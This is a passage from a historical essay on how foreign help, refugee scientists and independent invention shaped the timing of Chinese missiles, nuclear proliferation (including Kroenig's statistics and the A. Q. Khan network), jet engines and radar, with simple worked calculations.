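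The next missile, the DF-2, was a better test of what Chinese engineers could do on their own. It failed on its first launch in March 1962 because they had not allowed for vibrations that weakened the engine structure. They had learned to copy a missile but did not fully understand how its parts affected one another. Qian led the investigation, and the DF-2 flew successfully in June 1964, nearly seven years after the meeting in Moscow. In October 1966, a DF-2 carried a live nuclear warhead to a test site, where the warhead exploded.

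Erickson also notes that in 1962 Qian recommended a scheduling method that the US Navy had used for its Polaris missile. The Navy developed the method in the late 1950s, after Qian had left the United States, so he can't have brought it with him. But his American training would have helped him recognise its value and explain it to others.

Soviet help probably saved China more time than Qian did. An academy of recent graduates could hardly have launched anything like the DF-1 in 1960 without Soviet missiles and blueprints. The missiles would still have arrived without Qian, and about 100 other Western-trained specialists returned to China at around the same time. His absence would probably have mattered more after 1960, when the Chinese had to design missiles themselves. It might also have mattered earlier, if the leadership had assigned more of its scarce engineers to aircraft instead of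 missiles.

### Refugee scientists and American patents

Nazi Germany drove out many of its scientists. A law of 7 April 1933 removed Jews from the civil service, which included university professors, and more than 1,200 Jewish academics lost their posts. Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who had all worked in Germany, became leading scientists on the Manhattan Project. Peierls and Frisch, whose memorandum led to the MAUD report, were refugees too.

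Weapons physicists worked in secret and rarely patented their work, so their influence is hard to measure. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, therefore studied chemists. They identified 535 university chemists in Germany and Austria, including 93 whom the authorities dismissed and 26 who then worked in the United States. Together, the 535 patented inventions in 166 categories of American patent between 1920 and 1970. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these categories, and the researchers used the other 106 as the comparison group.

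The economists then counted patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own. In the émigrés' fields, the average rose from 149.3 patents a year in each category before 1933 to 287.3 afterwards. In the comparison fields it rose from 218.4 to 248.6. The extra increase was:

(287.3 − 149.3) − (248.6 − 218.4) = 107.8 patents a year

Adjusting for other influences, such as the age of each field, gives a more cautious estimate of 75.4, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison fields.

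To check whether the émigrés had moved into fields that were about to grow anyway, the economists used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have chosen a field for its prospects in the United States. This gave a larger estimated increase, 71 per cent. They suggest that prejudice had kept émigrés out of some of the most promising American fields, so that the simpler comparison understated their effect. The evidence is weaker when the calculation allows each field its own long-term trend, because many of the estimates for individual years are no longer statistically significant.

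The increase in patenting came from newcomers to the émigrés' fields, about three quarters of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories. Inventors already active in those fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' 47 co-inventors had eight patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of the later ones in the émigrés' fields. Some of them were probably starting their careers and would have patented something anyway, but their choice of field suggests that they learned from the émigrés.

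If rocket engineers pass on their skills in the same way, the Soviet Union lost much of what the Germans could have taught because it kept them on an island, Gorodomlya. It began sending young engineers there for training only in early 1951, months before the first Germans went home. In chemistry, however, the refugees' effect on American patents was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, more than 15 years after the dismissals began in 1933. The refugee physicists affected the war much sooner because they worked on the bomb themselves.

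## States that helped other states build nuclear weapons

Soviet experts helped China build plants to make material for an atomic bomb while others were teaching Chinese engineers to copy the R-2 missile. France gave Israel similar help in the same years, and China later helped Pakistan. All three recipients obtained nuclear weapons. Nine more countries received this kind of help between 1971 and 1997. None of them had acquired a nuclear weapon by 2000, but one of them, North Korea, tested one in 2006.

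These figures come from *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a statistical study of sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning help with weapon design, weapon-grade material or the plants that make it. Kroenig leaves out missiles, bombers, research reactors, power stations, uranium mining and scientific exchanges because they matter less to a weapons programme.

A government that helps another build nuclear weapons may later face an enemy armed with them, and it gives up some of the advantage it paid for. France nevertheless began helping Israel before testing a bomb of its own.

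### The United States and Britain

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to combine American and British work on the bomb. About two dozen scientists from Britain's mission went to Los Alamos, including Fuchs and William Penney, who later led the design of the British bomb. In a review of Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2012) says that Washington essentially accepted that this partnership would lead to a British bomb after the war.

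The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 banned sharing information about weapons with other countries, including Britain, but British scientists kept the knowledge they already had. Dennis points out that Britain had Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had only his documents. Yet Britain tested its first bomb more than three years after the Soviet Union did. Its experienced designers did not make up for its late decision to build a bomb, in January 1947, or its much smaller budget, and it too had to build its own reactors and plants.

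The United States and Britain resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, so Congress had more reason to want British help and fewer secrets to keep from Britain. Under an agreement of 3 July, the two governments exchanged information about weapon design, and Britain soon based warheads on American ones. Britain already had nuclear weapons, but the help spared its designers a lot of work on later ones.

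### France and Israel

According to Kroenig, Israel's nuclear programme in 1958 consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France built a large reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and a plant to separate the plutonium. It also supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. The help continued until 1965. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but Kroenig dates its first to 1967.

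France saw Egypt as a threat because it supported the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. French and Israeli forces had attacked Egypt together in 1956 during the Suez crisis. An Israeli bomb would make things harder for Egypt and posed little danger to France. Wellerstein finds that this explanation fits the French archives, which are open enough to show who made the decisions and why.

The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the Israeli programme had advanced, the United States had few ways left to stop it. French help saved Israel engineering work and also shortened the time other governments had to intervene.

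### The Soviet Union and China

In the October 1957 agreement that brought China the R-2, Moscow also promised a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. Rivals had tried to remove the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that June, and he wanted the support of China's leader, Mao Zedong.

From 1958 to 1960 the Soviet Union supplied key parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig says Moscow did this partly because it feared an American attack on China after the Taiwan Strait crisis. This fear may explain why deliveries continued, but Moscow had agreed to help ten months before the crisis.

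Khrushchev soon had second thoughts. Mao spoke lightly of nuclear war, and China's shelling of the Taiwanese-held islands had risked drawing the Soviet Union into one. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not send the sample bomb for the time being, citing its talks with the West on banning nuclear tests. In the summer of 1960, with the two communist parties quarrelling openly, the Soviet Union recalled its experts. China tested its own bomb on 16 October 1964.

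### China and Pakistan

China later became a supplier itself. Kroenig reports that from 1981 to 1986 China gave Pakistan a weapon design, a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium and enrichment technology. Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working, so Pakistan could learn from their experience as well as from documents. China and Pakistan were both rivals of India, which had fought wars with each of them and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

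Kroenig cites a judgement that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its bomb without the plans China gave it. Dennis thinks the plans saved little time, because the Pakistanis still had to learn for themselves how to build a bomb.

The dates partly support Dennis. Pakistan reportedly received the design and uranium in 1982, but Kroenig dates its first assembled weapon to 1990. Lack of skill may explain only part of the eight-year gap. Pakistan depended on American aid during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and clear evidence of a bomb would have put that aid at risk. Pakistan did not test a weapon until May 1998.

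| Supplier and recipient | Main period of help | Recipient's first weapon | Years from first help to first weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 1943–1946 | 1952 (test) | 9 |
| France and Israel | 1958–1965 | 1967 (assembly) | 9 |
| Soviet Union and China | 1958–1960 | 1964 (test) | 6 |
| China and Pakistan | 1981–1986 | 1990 (assembly) | 9 |

China received help for the shortest time and got a bomb the fastest. But its leaders also gave the project high priority, and scientists trained abroad worked on it, as they did on missiles. The time each state took to get a bomb is therefore not an estimate of how much time the help saved.

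### A. Q. Khan's network

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands for a supplier of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He stole centrifuge plans and took them home to Pakistan, which based its enrichment programme on them. Between 1987 and 2002 he and his associates supplied the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also received a weapon design.

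Khan's customers got much less than Israel had got from France. According to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, they received incomplete plans and used or broken parts, but not the skill to use them. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete weapons plant that Khan apparently promised. He notes that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, often bought advanced weapons that his forces could not operate.

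American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and had infiltrated the network thoroughly enough to track parts from the factory. In 2003 the authorities intercepted a ship carrying some of these parts, and Libya gave up its programme that December.

It is unclear whether Khan was acting for Pakistan or for himself. Wellerstein thinks senior officials at least permitted some of the sales, but points out that a sum too small to influence a state may be very tempting to an individual. In *Shopping for Bombs*, a review of a book on the network, Perkovich (2006) warns against explaining the whole affair by Khan's character, because that would distract from flaws in the international system.

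### Why a state would help

Kroenig (2010), in *Exporting the Bomb*, starts from the idea that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states more than weak ones. He calls a state strong if it could invade the country acquiring the bomb. A strong state can no longer safely attack or threaten that country once it has the bomb. The strong state also has to watch the new arsenal, may be pulled into crises nearby, and loses influence over allies that no longer need its protection. A state that could never have invaded loses much less, and it gains if the new weapons restrain a stronger rival.

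Kroenig concludes that a state is more likely to give sensitive assistance if:

- it is weak compared with the recipient, so that it is not giving up military options of its own;
- it shares an enemy with the recipient;
- it does not depend on a superpower for its security.

The last condition matters because superpowers lose when nuclear weapons spread almost anywhere, so they press other countries not to help. Dalton (2026) describes how the United States, often in cooperation with the Soviet Union, used institutions, alliances and its own laws to discourage other countries from seeking the bomb.

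Kroenig's statistical study *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) found that a supplier's strategic position was the most important influence on whether it supplied nuclear technology. The study found no support for economic motives, although many people assume that governments sell the technology because they need the money.

French help to Israel fits Kroenig's theory well. Soviet help to China does not, because the Soviet Union was a superpower arming a neighbour it could have invaded. The two countries did share an enemy in the United States, and the Soviet change of mind after two years is closer to what Kroenig would expect. China's help to Pakistan fits best on the condition of a shared enemy, since both countries wanted to restrain India.

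American nuclear cooperation with Britain also fits the theory poorly, and Kroenig's definition excludes it. Ending cooperation in 1946 made sense for a superpower protecting its position. The United States agreed to resume it in 1958, which makes sense mainly because Britain already had the bomb and the United States had little left to lose by helping.

Kroenig can reply that the theory describes probabilities and allows for exceptions. Wellerstein finds it hard to say what a probability means for an actual government decision, especially in a state as divided as Pakistan, where officials may have had different aims.

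### Were recipients more likely to get the bomb?

Kroenig tested whether assistance helps countries acquire nuclear weapons by compiling a record for each country in each year from 1945 to 2000. He required at least two sources for every case of assistance. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance.

He then estimated how assistance changed a country's hazard, which is roughly its chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year if it does not have them yet. The statistical model also took account of wealth, industry, military rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government. Across 156 countries, the estimated effect was:

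hazard with assistance ÷ hazard without = e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

This is an increase of 711 per cent. Most of those countries never tried to build a bomb, however, so the more useful result covers the 18 that had weapons programmes:

e^1.478 ≈ 4.4

An aided programme was therefore more than four times as likely to succeed in a given year as a similar unaided one. If an unaided programme had a steady 3 per cent chance of success each year, it would take 33 years on average, while an aided programme with 4.4 times that chance would take less than eight. Some unaided programmes would have given up, so the 25-year difference is not a realistic estimate of the time saved.

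The estimate is also very uncertain. Kroenig gives a standard error of 0.694 for the coefficient of 1.478, which implies a 95 per cent range of:

e^(1.478 ± 1.96 × 0.694) ≈ 1.1 to 17

Assistance could therefore have made almost no difference to countries with weapons programmes, or a huge one.

Countries that received help already differed from other countries. Before any adjustment, 75 per cent of the yearly records for recipients showed an industrialised country, compared with 23 per cent for the others, and 76 per cent showed a country with a long-running military rival, compared with 27 per cent. To account for these differences, Kroenig matched each recipient's record with a similar record from a country that had no help. The estimated increase in the hazard then rose to more than 1,200 per cent.

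Matching can correct only for measured differences, so it can't account for how determined a country's leaders were. The data also include very few successes. Kroenig got similar results when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, but each test still included two of the three countries that received help and built nuclear weapons.

He is also inconsistent about Egypt. He says it wanted the bomb and failed because suppliers turned it down, but his list of recipients includes Egypt, with French help on plutonium from 1980. He also says Iraq and Taiwan received only a little help. If the amount matters that much, a yes-or-no measure of assistance loses important information.

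Industrial capacity mattered even more than assistance in Kroenig's results. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons of a similar country that did not. This supports the idea that a recipient needs the capacity to use the help it gets, although the measure is too crude to show which industries a weapons programme needs.

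### The dispute over civilian aid

Kroenig excludes ordinary civilian cooperation, but Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that even training nuclear scientists or supplying research and power reactors made the recipient more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. For example, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 test.

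Politics also influences which countries receive civilian nuclear aid. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 and concluded that governments use them to strengthen allies, to win over their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A country with dangerous neighbours may therefore be more likely both to receive nuclear aid and to want the bomb, so some of the apparent effect of the aid could come from the danger.

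*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues the opposite. A civilian programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but it also draws the attention of foreign governments and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. *Supply to Deny* adds that Fuhrmann's line of research has drawn attention away from how nuclear supply has helped prevent the spread of weapons. A supplier can, for example, insist on inspections or stop sending fuel.

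Giving technical aid may also show a supplier how competent the recipient is. In the mathematical model of *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining*, aid speeds up a possible weapons programme, but what the supplier learns helps it judge better what to offer in return for restraint. If the recipient turns out to be highly competent, though, the aid may have helped it build a bomb.

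These arguments are about both whether a country decides to build a weapon and how quickly it can build one. Training and reactors can shorten a weapons programme even if most countries that receive them never start one.

### When help slows a programme down

Montgomery argues that help can delay a recipient. Pakistan had planned to use a simpler centrifuge before it switched to Khan's stolen design, and it then had to change all its enrichment plans. Montgomery cites an estimate by the researcher Scott Kemp that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two on average. If Pakistan could have matched that average:

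time saved by the stolen plans = 2 − 6 = −4 years

The actual loss was probably smaller, because Pakistan had weak industry and might well have taken more than two years with the simpler machine.

Iran and Libya received the same difficult centrifuge design from Khan. Iran recognised that the design was poor but did not test a new one until 2009. North Korea chose a better Pakistani model and learned to make the parts itself. Its first bomb, in 2006, used plutonium rather than uranium enriched in centrifuges, so Khan's help had not brought that test forward. Montgomery had already concluded in *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005) that none of Khan's three customers had significantly cut its development time. Kroenig's 2009 article quoted an American intelligence estimate that Iran might be able to make nuclear weapons as early as that year, largely thanks to Pakistan, but no Iranian bomb appeared.

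Poor management made matters worse. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed destructively, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Montgomery observes that governments that seek foreign help are often the least able to use it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues, in a book discussed in ISSF's *Roundtable 6 3*, that states run by rules and professional administrators are far more likely to succeed than those run through personal loyalty, because they cope better with leaders who meddle.

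Buying from a network also made programmes easier to discover. Khan's customers used many of the same parts, so governments learned which orders to watch for. Their knowledge of the equipment later helped them sabotage Iran's enrichment. Israel's help from France was easier to conceal, and Dimona was well advanced before Washington understood what it was.

Montgomery's examples are weaker evidence against Kroenig's general result than they appear. They come mainly from a network that sold plans and parts, while France and China sent people who could make a plant work. Even when a programme was slow, the help may have sped it up. Libya would probably have had no serious enrichment programme without Khan, and North Korea's centrifuges no doubt helped it build a larger arsenal, as Montgomery accepts. The evidence therefore does not fully support his conclusion that the spread of centrifuges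 on balance helped prevent nuclear weapons.

### Can a supplier take its help back?

Moscow tried to do so in China. It withheld the sample bomb and called its experts home, but it could not undo the training, and much of the equipment for the uranium plant at Lanzhou had already arrived. The plant made its first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964, and China used some of its uranium in the bomb tested that October. Work on the plutonium reactor at Jiuquan was much less advanced when the experts left, and the reactor did not start up until 1966.

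The lack of a sample bomb probably didn't delay China's first test by much. Even with a complete design from 1959, China could not have tested a bomb before it had the uranium. If the Lanzhou plant had kept to the same schedule, the test could have come at most nine months earlier, and probably less, since the plant needed time to make enough uranium for a bomb. The loss of the experts may have caused a longer delay, because they could have helped finish the plant sooner.

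Timing also mattered when France withdrew its help. President Charles de Gaulle decided in 1960 to end official French help at Dimona, but he let French companies finish their contracts, and Israel got its reactor and plutonium plant. In 1978 France stopped work on a plutonium plant for Pakistan before it was complete. Pakistan had to use uranium for its first weapons, which it could do only because it had Khan's plans and Chinese help.

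A supplier that stops helping also loses any influence the help had given it. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear plants, some of which Soviet engineers had helped to build.

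## How several countries invented jet engines and radar separately

Guarding secrets and choosing customers will not stop a rival from inventing the same technology for itself. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had jet engines running in 1937, and eight countries developed radar between 1934 and 1939, mostly in secret from one another. Such cases come closest to showing T(without), the date by which a rival would succeed unaided.

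### Why engineers doubted the jet engine

A jet engine's turbine has to drive its compressor, and only the energy left in the hot gas pushes the aircraft forward. In the 1920s most engineers thought that too little energy would be left. Suppose that a perfect compressor needs 1 unit of work and a perfect turbine could get *R* units from the hot gas. Real machines waste some, so if the compressor has efficiency *c* and the turbine has efficiency *t*:

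surplus = *t* × *R* − 1 ÷ *c*

Whittle planned to compress the air to four times its original pressure. If the gas then enters the turbine at about 580 °C, *R* is about 2 at sea level. Critics expected his compressor to be 65 per cent efficient at best, while he assumed 80 per cent. If the turbine is as efficient as the compressor:

at 65 per cent: 0.65 × 2 − 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ −0.24

at 80 per cent: 0.80 × 2 − 1 ÷ 0.80 = 0.35

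The first engine could not keep itself turning, while the second would produce surplus energy. Hotter gas would raise *R* but destroy the turbine blades. Whittle (1945) pointed out in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* that the cold air at high altitude also raises *R*. At −56 °C, *R* is about 2.66, and even the inefficient engine has a surplus of 0.19.

### Whittle and von Ohain

Whittle was an RAF pilot on an instructors' course when he thought of using a turbine to produce a jet. He applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry turned the idea down as impractical, and so did the companies he approached. In 1935 he let the patent lapse by not paying the renewal fee. Two former RAF officers then found investors for him, and in March 1936 they set up a company, Power Jets, with £2,000.

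Whittle was still a serving officer, and *Frank Whittle* (Coar, 2002) reports that the Air Ministry limited his work for Power Jets to six hours a week. His engine first ran on 12 April 1937 and accelerated out of control to about half its intended speed. This happened several times, and he recalled that people nearby ran away. The manufacturer soon forbade speeds above 12,000 revolutions a minute in its open factory, although he had designed the engine for 17,750.

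Von Ohain was a physics student at Göttingen who disliked the noise and vibration of propeller aircraft. He began thinking about jet propulsion in 1933 and paid a garage mechanic, Max Hahn, to build a model. When the project became too expensive, his professor recommended him to the aircraft manufacturer Ernst Heinkel, who hired both men in April 1936. Like Whittle, von Ohain found it hard to keep fuel burning steadily in a fast stream of air. He ran his first engine on hydrogen, which burns very easily, so he could test the compressor and turbine before solving that problem.

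| | Whittle | Von Ohain |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | January 1930 | 1935 or 1936 |
| Initial funding | £2,000 from private investors | Heinkel's company |
| First engine run | 12 April 1937, on liquid fuel | March or September 1937, on hydrogen |
| First flight | 15 May 1941 | 27 August 1939 |

Sources disagree about the date of von Ohain's patent. The German patent office's biography, *Hans-Joachim Pabst von Ohain*, says he applied in 1936, while *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) says he received a patent in November 1935. The date of his first engine run matters more in deciding who was first. Von Ohain remembered it as March 1937, a few weeks before Whittle's engine ran, but Heinkel wrote that the tests began in September. Even if von Ohain was right, Whittle was the first to run an engine on the kind of fuel an aircraft would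 carry.

Germany flew its first jet almost 21 months before Britain did. That lead had nearly disappeared by the second half of 1944, when the German Me 262 and the British Meteor both entered service, so neither country ever had a useful monopoly on jet fighters.

The Air Ministry rejected Whittle in 1930, and Air & Space Forces Magazine blames official opposition for delaying him by five years. But the ministry later held some of the shares in Power Jets and let him stay at Cambridge University for an extra year, which Whittle described as a device to let him continue with the engine. *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Russell's review of a book by the historian Hermione Giffard, credits another historian, Andrew Nahum, with showing that Whittle received significant government support. Full funding came only after a successful 20-minute run in June 1939, when Heinkel had already been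 paying for von Ohain's work for three years.

Von Ohain's engines never went into production. The Me 262 used an engine from Junkers, where Herbert Wagner had begun a separate project by 1936. Mortimer's *Thesis on the development of the jet engine* cites figures showing that Rolls-Royce and de Havilland had built 745 jet engines by 1945, a ninth of the combined output of Junkers and BMW. These totals are a poor measure of skill. Germany lacked the metals for advanced piston engines, so it designed jets that unskilled workers, many of them slave labourers, could build cheaply, but the engines were unreliable.

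### Lyulka's engines in the Soviet Union

Arkhip Lyulka, an engineer at Kharkov in Soviet Ukraine, proposed a jet engine in about 1937. His 1938 design was meant to produce about 500 kilograms of thrust. The German invasion interrupted the work, and the government did not order him to develop an engine until May 1944. He had an experimental engine on a test stand in March 1945, but the Soviet Union still had no jet engine fit for an aircraft.

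Lyulka's TR-1 first ran on 9 August 1946, more than nine years after Whittle's engine. It produced about 1,300 kilograms of thrust, less than he had planned, and burned more fuel. The next month, Britain agreed to sell the Soviet Union the Nene, a far more powerful engine. The nine-year gap overstates how long Soviet engineers needed to develop a jet engine on their own, because the government gave them little support for most of that time. Captured German engines, which had reached the Soviet Union by 1946, may have shortened the gap slightly, although Lyulka preferred his own designs.

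### Had von Ohain seen Whittle's patent?

The Air Ministry did not make Whittle's patent secret, so anyone could read it from April 1931. According to the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*, by Whittle's son Ian, the German Trade Commission in London bought copies and distributed them to research establishments and manufacturers. Mortimer adds that the Berlin patent office registered the patent in August 1931. He suspects that von Ohain's professors at Göttingen discussed it, since several worked on related machines, but nobody has shown that they mentioned it to von Ohain.

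Von Ohain later saw Whittle's patent. He told his biographer that his lawyer found it while they were preparing his own application, before he built the Heinkel engine. He thought nobody was seriously pursuing the idea, and he had to narrow his own claims because of the patent. Sears (2002), in *Hans J. P. von Ohain*, writes that the two men ran their engines "totally unknown to each other". That may be true of their experiments, but von Ohain knew of Whittle's design. According to Wright State University's *A Birthday, One Hundred Years Ago* (2011), the inventors compared their histories after they met and concluded that they had worked independently.

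The engines' designs support that conclusion. Gas flowed along the shaft in Whittle's turbine, as in a windmill, but inwards from the rim in von Ohain's. Von Ohain also thought Whittle's compressor looked monstrous. Someone copying the patent would probably have kept more of its design. The patent also could not have helped von Ohain much with combustion, because Whittle had not yet solved that problem when he wrote it.

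If "independent" strictly means that an inventor had never come across the idea, von Ohain's independence is unproven. Even Whittle might not meet that standard. A Frenchman, Maxime Guillaume, had patented a similar engine in 1921, and Whittle had to delete a drawing of a jet engine without a turbine from his own patent application because others had already described such an engine at least twice. Whittle presumably had not known of those earlier descriptions. Both men were independent in the weaker sense that each solved the engineering problems without the other's help.

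The second meaning matters more to a government trying to protect a lead. British companies could read Whittle's patent as easily as German companies could, but no British company built the engine. Keeping the patent secret would have hidden the idea from some German engineers but probably gained Britain little time, because Heinkel was willing to spend money on the problem and already had someone with a design.

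### Radar in eight countries

A radar transmitter sends out short pulses of radio waves, and a receiver picks up the echoes from aircraft or ships. The delay gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

An echo that arrives after a thousandth of a second comes from an object 150 kilometres away. Most systems find the object's direction by turning the aerial or comparing the signals at several aerials.

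The idea of radar was much older than the first practical sets. In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that detected ships by reflected radio waves, but neither the German navy nor shipping companies wanted it. Thirty years later, fast bombers had given governments a much stronger reason to pay for radar.

| Country | Date | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | January 1934 | Detected an aircraft near Leningrad at about 600 metres |
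| Germany | 1934–1935 | Detected ships, at first with continuous waves and then with pulses |
| France | 1934–1935 | Tested an obstacle detector, later fitted to the liner *Normandie* |
| United States | December 1934 | Received pulsed echoes from an aircraft about a mile away |
| Britain | February 1935 | Detected a bomber eight miles away by its reflection of a BBC broadcast |
| Italy | 1936 | Tested an experimental set using continuous waves |
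| Japan | 1936 | Detected aircraft passing between a transmitter and a receiver |
| Netherlands | By 1938 | Built a pulsed set for anti-aircraft guns |

Britain had detected aircraft with radio pulses by June 1935, about six months after the United States. The radar programmes are better evidence of independent invention than the jet engines, because governments kept them secret and no team could learn from a patent what another was building. But all the teams had read the same open research. In 1925 two American physicists, Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve, measured the height of an electrically charged layer of the atmosphere by timing radio pulses that bounced off it. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the British work, had also studied the atmosphere by radio.

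### Britain's air-defence system in 1940

Britain and Germany both had working radar when war began in September 1939. Germany's Freya radar used shorter waves than Britain's Chain Home stations, and its operators could move it and turn it in any direction. Chain Home's fixed towers faced only out to sea and measured height poorly. Yet Britain got much more from radar in the Battle of Britain in the summer of 1940, because the RAF had built a system to use what radar detected.

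The radar stations telephoned their sightings to the headquarters of Fighter Command. Staff there compared overlapping reports, corrected errors and passed a single track to the regional control rooms. Observers on the ground followed the bombers after they crossed the coast. Controllers plotted friendly and enemy aircraft on map tables and directed the fighter pilots by radio. The RAF had begun practising such interceptions in 1936, well before most of the radar stations existed.

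The system had to work quickly. Suppose that a station detects bombers 100 miles away, flying at 200 miles an hour, and that fighters need 15 minutes to take off and climb. The time left for reporting and decisions is:

100 ÷ 200 × 60 − 15 = 15 minutes

Radar would not help fighters intercept bombers in time if its reports took 20 minutes to reach the airfield. With prompt warning, the RAF could keep its fighters on the ground until it needed them, instead of wasting fuel and tiring pilots on constant patrols.

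A German agent who stole the drawings of Britain's Chain Home radar stations would have learned little about Britain's main advantage, which lay in telephone lines, procedures and trained staff. German engineers could already build good radar. The German air force had prepared mainly to attack, and developed radar-directed defences on a large scale only after British bombers began raiding Germany.

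### The cavity magnetron

Chain Home used waves between about 5 and 15 metres long, which required very large aerials. The width of a radar beam is roughly:

beam width in degrees ≈ 60 × wavelength ÷ width of aerial

A 6-degree beam therefore needs an aerial 100 metres wide at a wavelength of 10 metres, but only 1 metre wide at 10 centimetres. The smaller aerial would fit in an aircraft. But in the 1930s the usual valves (the electronic tubes that generated radio waves) produced too little power at such short wavelengths.

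The cavity magnetron solved this problem. It is a valve made from a copper block with several chambers cut around a central hole. A hot cathode in the middle releases electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so they sweep past the openings of the chambers. This makes the chambers resonate, much as a bottle does when someone blows across its mouth. Smaller chambers produce shorter waves.

Several groups invented the cavity magnetron. Hans Hollmann applied for a German patent in 1935, and Telefunken obtained the rights. Two Soviet engineers, Alekseev and Malairov, built working versions in 1936 and 1937 and published their results in 1940. A Japanese group working with the naval officer Yoji Ito had one producing about 500 watts in 1939. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran theirs at the University of Birmingham on 21 February 1940, at about 400 watts.

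The British group was therefore the last of the four, but Britain developed the magnetron fastest. Within months, engineers at the General Electric Company in Wembley had made a compact version that produced about 10,000 watts. A French engineer, Maurice Ponte, helped by bringing them magnetrons with an improved cathode in May 1940, just before France fell. Japan's navy put 10-centimetre radar on ships in 1942, but the sets were unreliable. An early magnetron was of limited use without good receivers and close cooperation between engineers and the armed forces.

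In September 1940 a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took a magnetron to the United States as a gift. Britain wanted American help because it could not spare the factories to exploit all its inventions. When engineers at Bell Laboratories X-rayed the magnetron, they found eight chambers, though the drawings showed six. The British had changed the design, so Bell copied the device instead of following the drawings. The Americans set up the Radiation Laboratory that October to develop microwave radar, and it grew from about 30 people to nearly 4,000 by 1945.

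There is no firm estimate of how much time the gift saved. American researchers already wanted to build microwave radar and had plenty of industrial capacity, so the main thing holding them back was probably the lack of a suitable valve. They could in principle have found one in the Soviet article of 1940, but an English translation appeared only in 1944. This suggests the gift saved them a good deal of time, even though the information was public.

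Germany got the British magnetron by capture. British commanders had hesitated to fly the device over enemy territory because its copper block was likely to survive a crash. In February 1943 a British bomber carrying a magnetron radar set came down near Rotterdam, only days after the RAF first used that type of set on operations. German engineers soon built receivers that could detect the set's signals, but Telefunken's airborne magnetron radar didn't enter service until April 1945, and only about 25 sets were used.

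Telefunken took 26 months to turn a captured example into working equipment, although it had held the rights to a similar valve for years. Britain had taken about as long to get from Randall and Boot's first magnetron to microwave radar in its night fighters. Bombing and shortages slowed the Germans, and they had neglected microwave research before the capture. The captured set may have helped them most by showing that microwave research was worth the effort. If so, it still saved them time, but far too little to affect the war.

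### Why inventions come in clusters

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas gave the classic explanation in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In their view, every large population contains some people of great ability, so the timing of an invention depends mostly on when the knowledge it combines becomes available. Nobody could have built a steamboat before steam engines existed. Once the parts exist and enough people want the result, several people are likely to invent it at around the same time.

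The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is more common than it looks, because researchers often drop a project when they learn that someone else has finished it. Several others may have been working towards a discovery that is credited to one person. Merton also studied 264 cases of multiple discovery with Elinor Barber. Military secrecy makes teams less likely to drop a project, because they may not know that a rival has succeeded. Secret radar programmes therefore left unusually clear evidence of duplication.

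The explanation fits radar well. The pulse experiments of the 1920s supplied the knowledge and bombers supplied the need. It fits the jet engine too, since engineers already had turbines and superchargers, the compressors that feed extra air to piston engines. But it does not mean that every rival will soon find every ripe invention. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with blindfolded people picking apples. If there are as many pickers as apples and each reaches out at random, the share of apples that exactly *k* people grasp is about:

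e^−1 ÷ *k*!

Exactly one person finds each of 37 per cent of the apples, two or more people find each of another 26 per cent, and nobody finds the remaining 37 per cent. Governments do not choose projects at random, and an obvious military need will lead many of them to the same one. Where the need is less obvious, the leading country may keep its monopoly for some time just because nobody else is looking.

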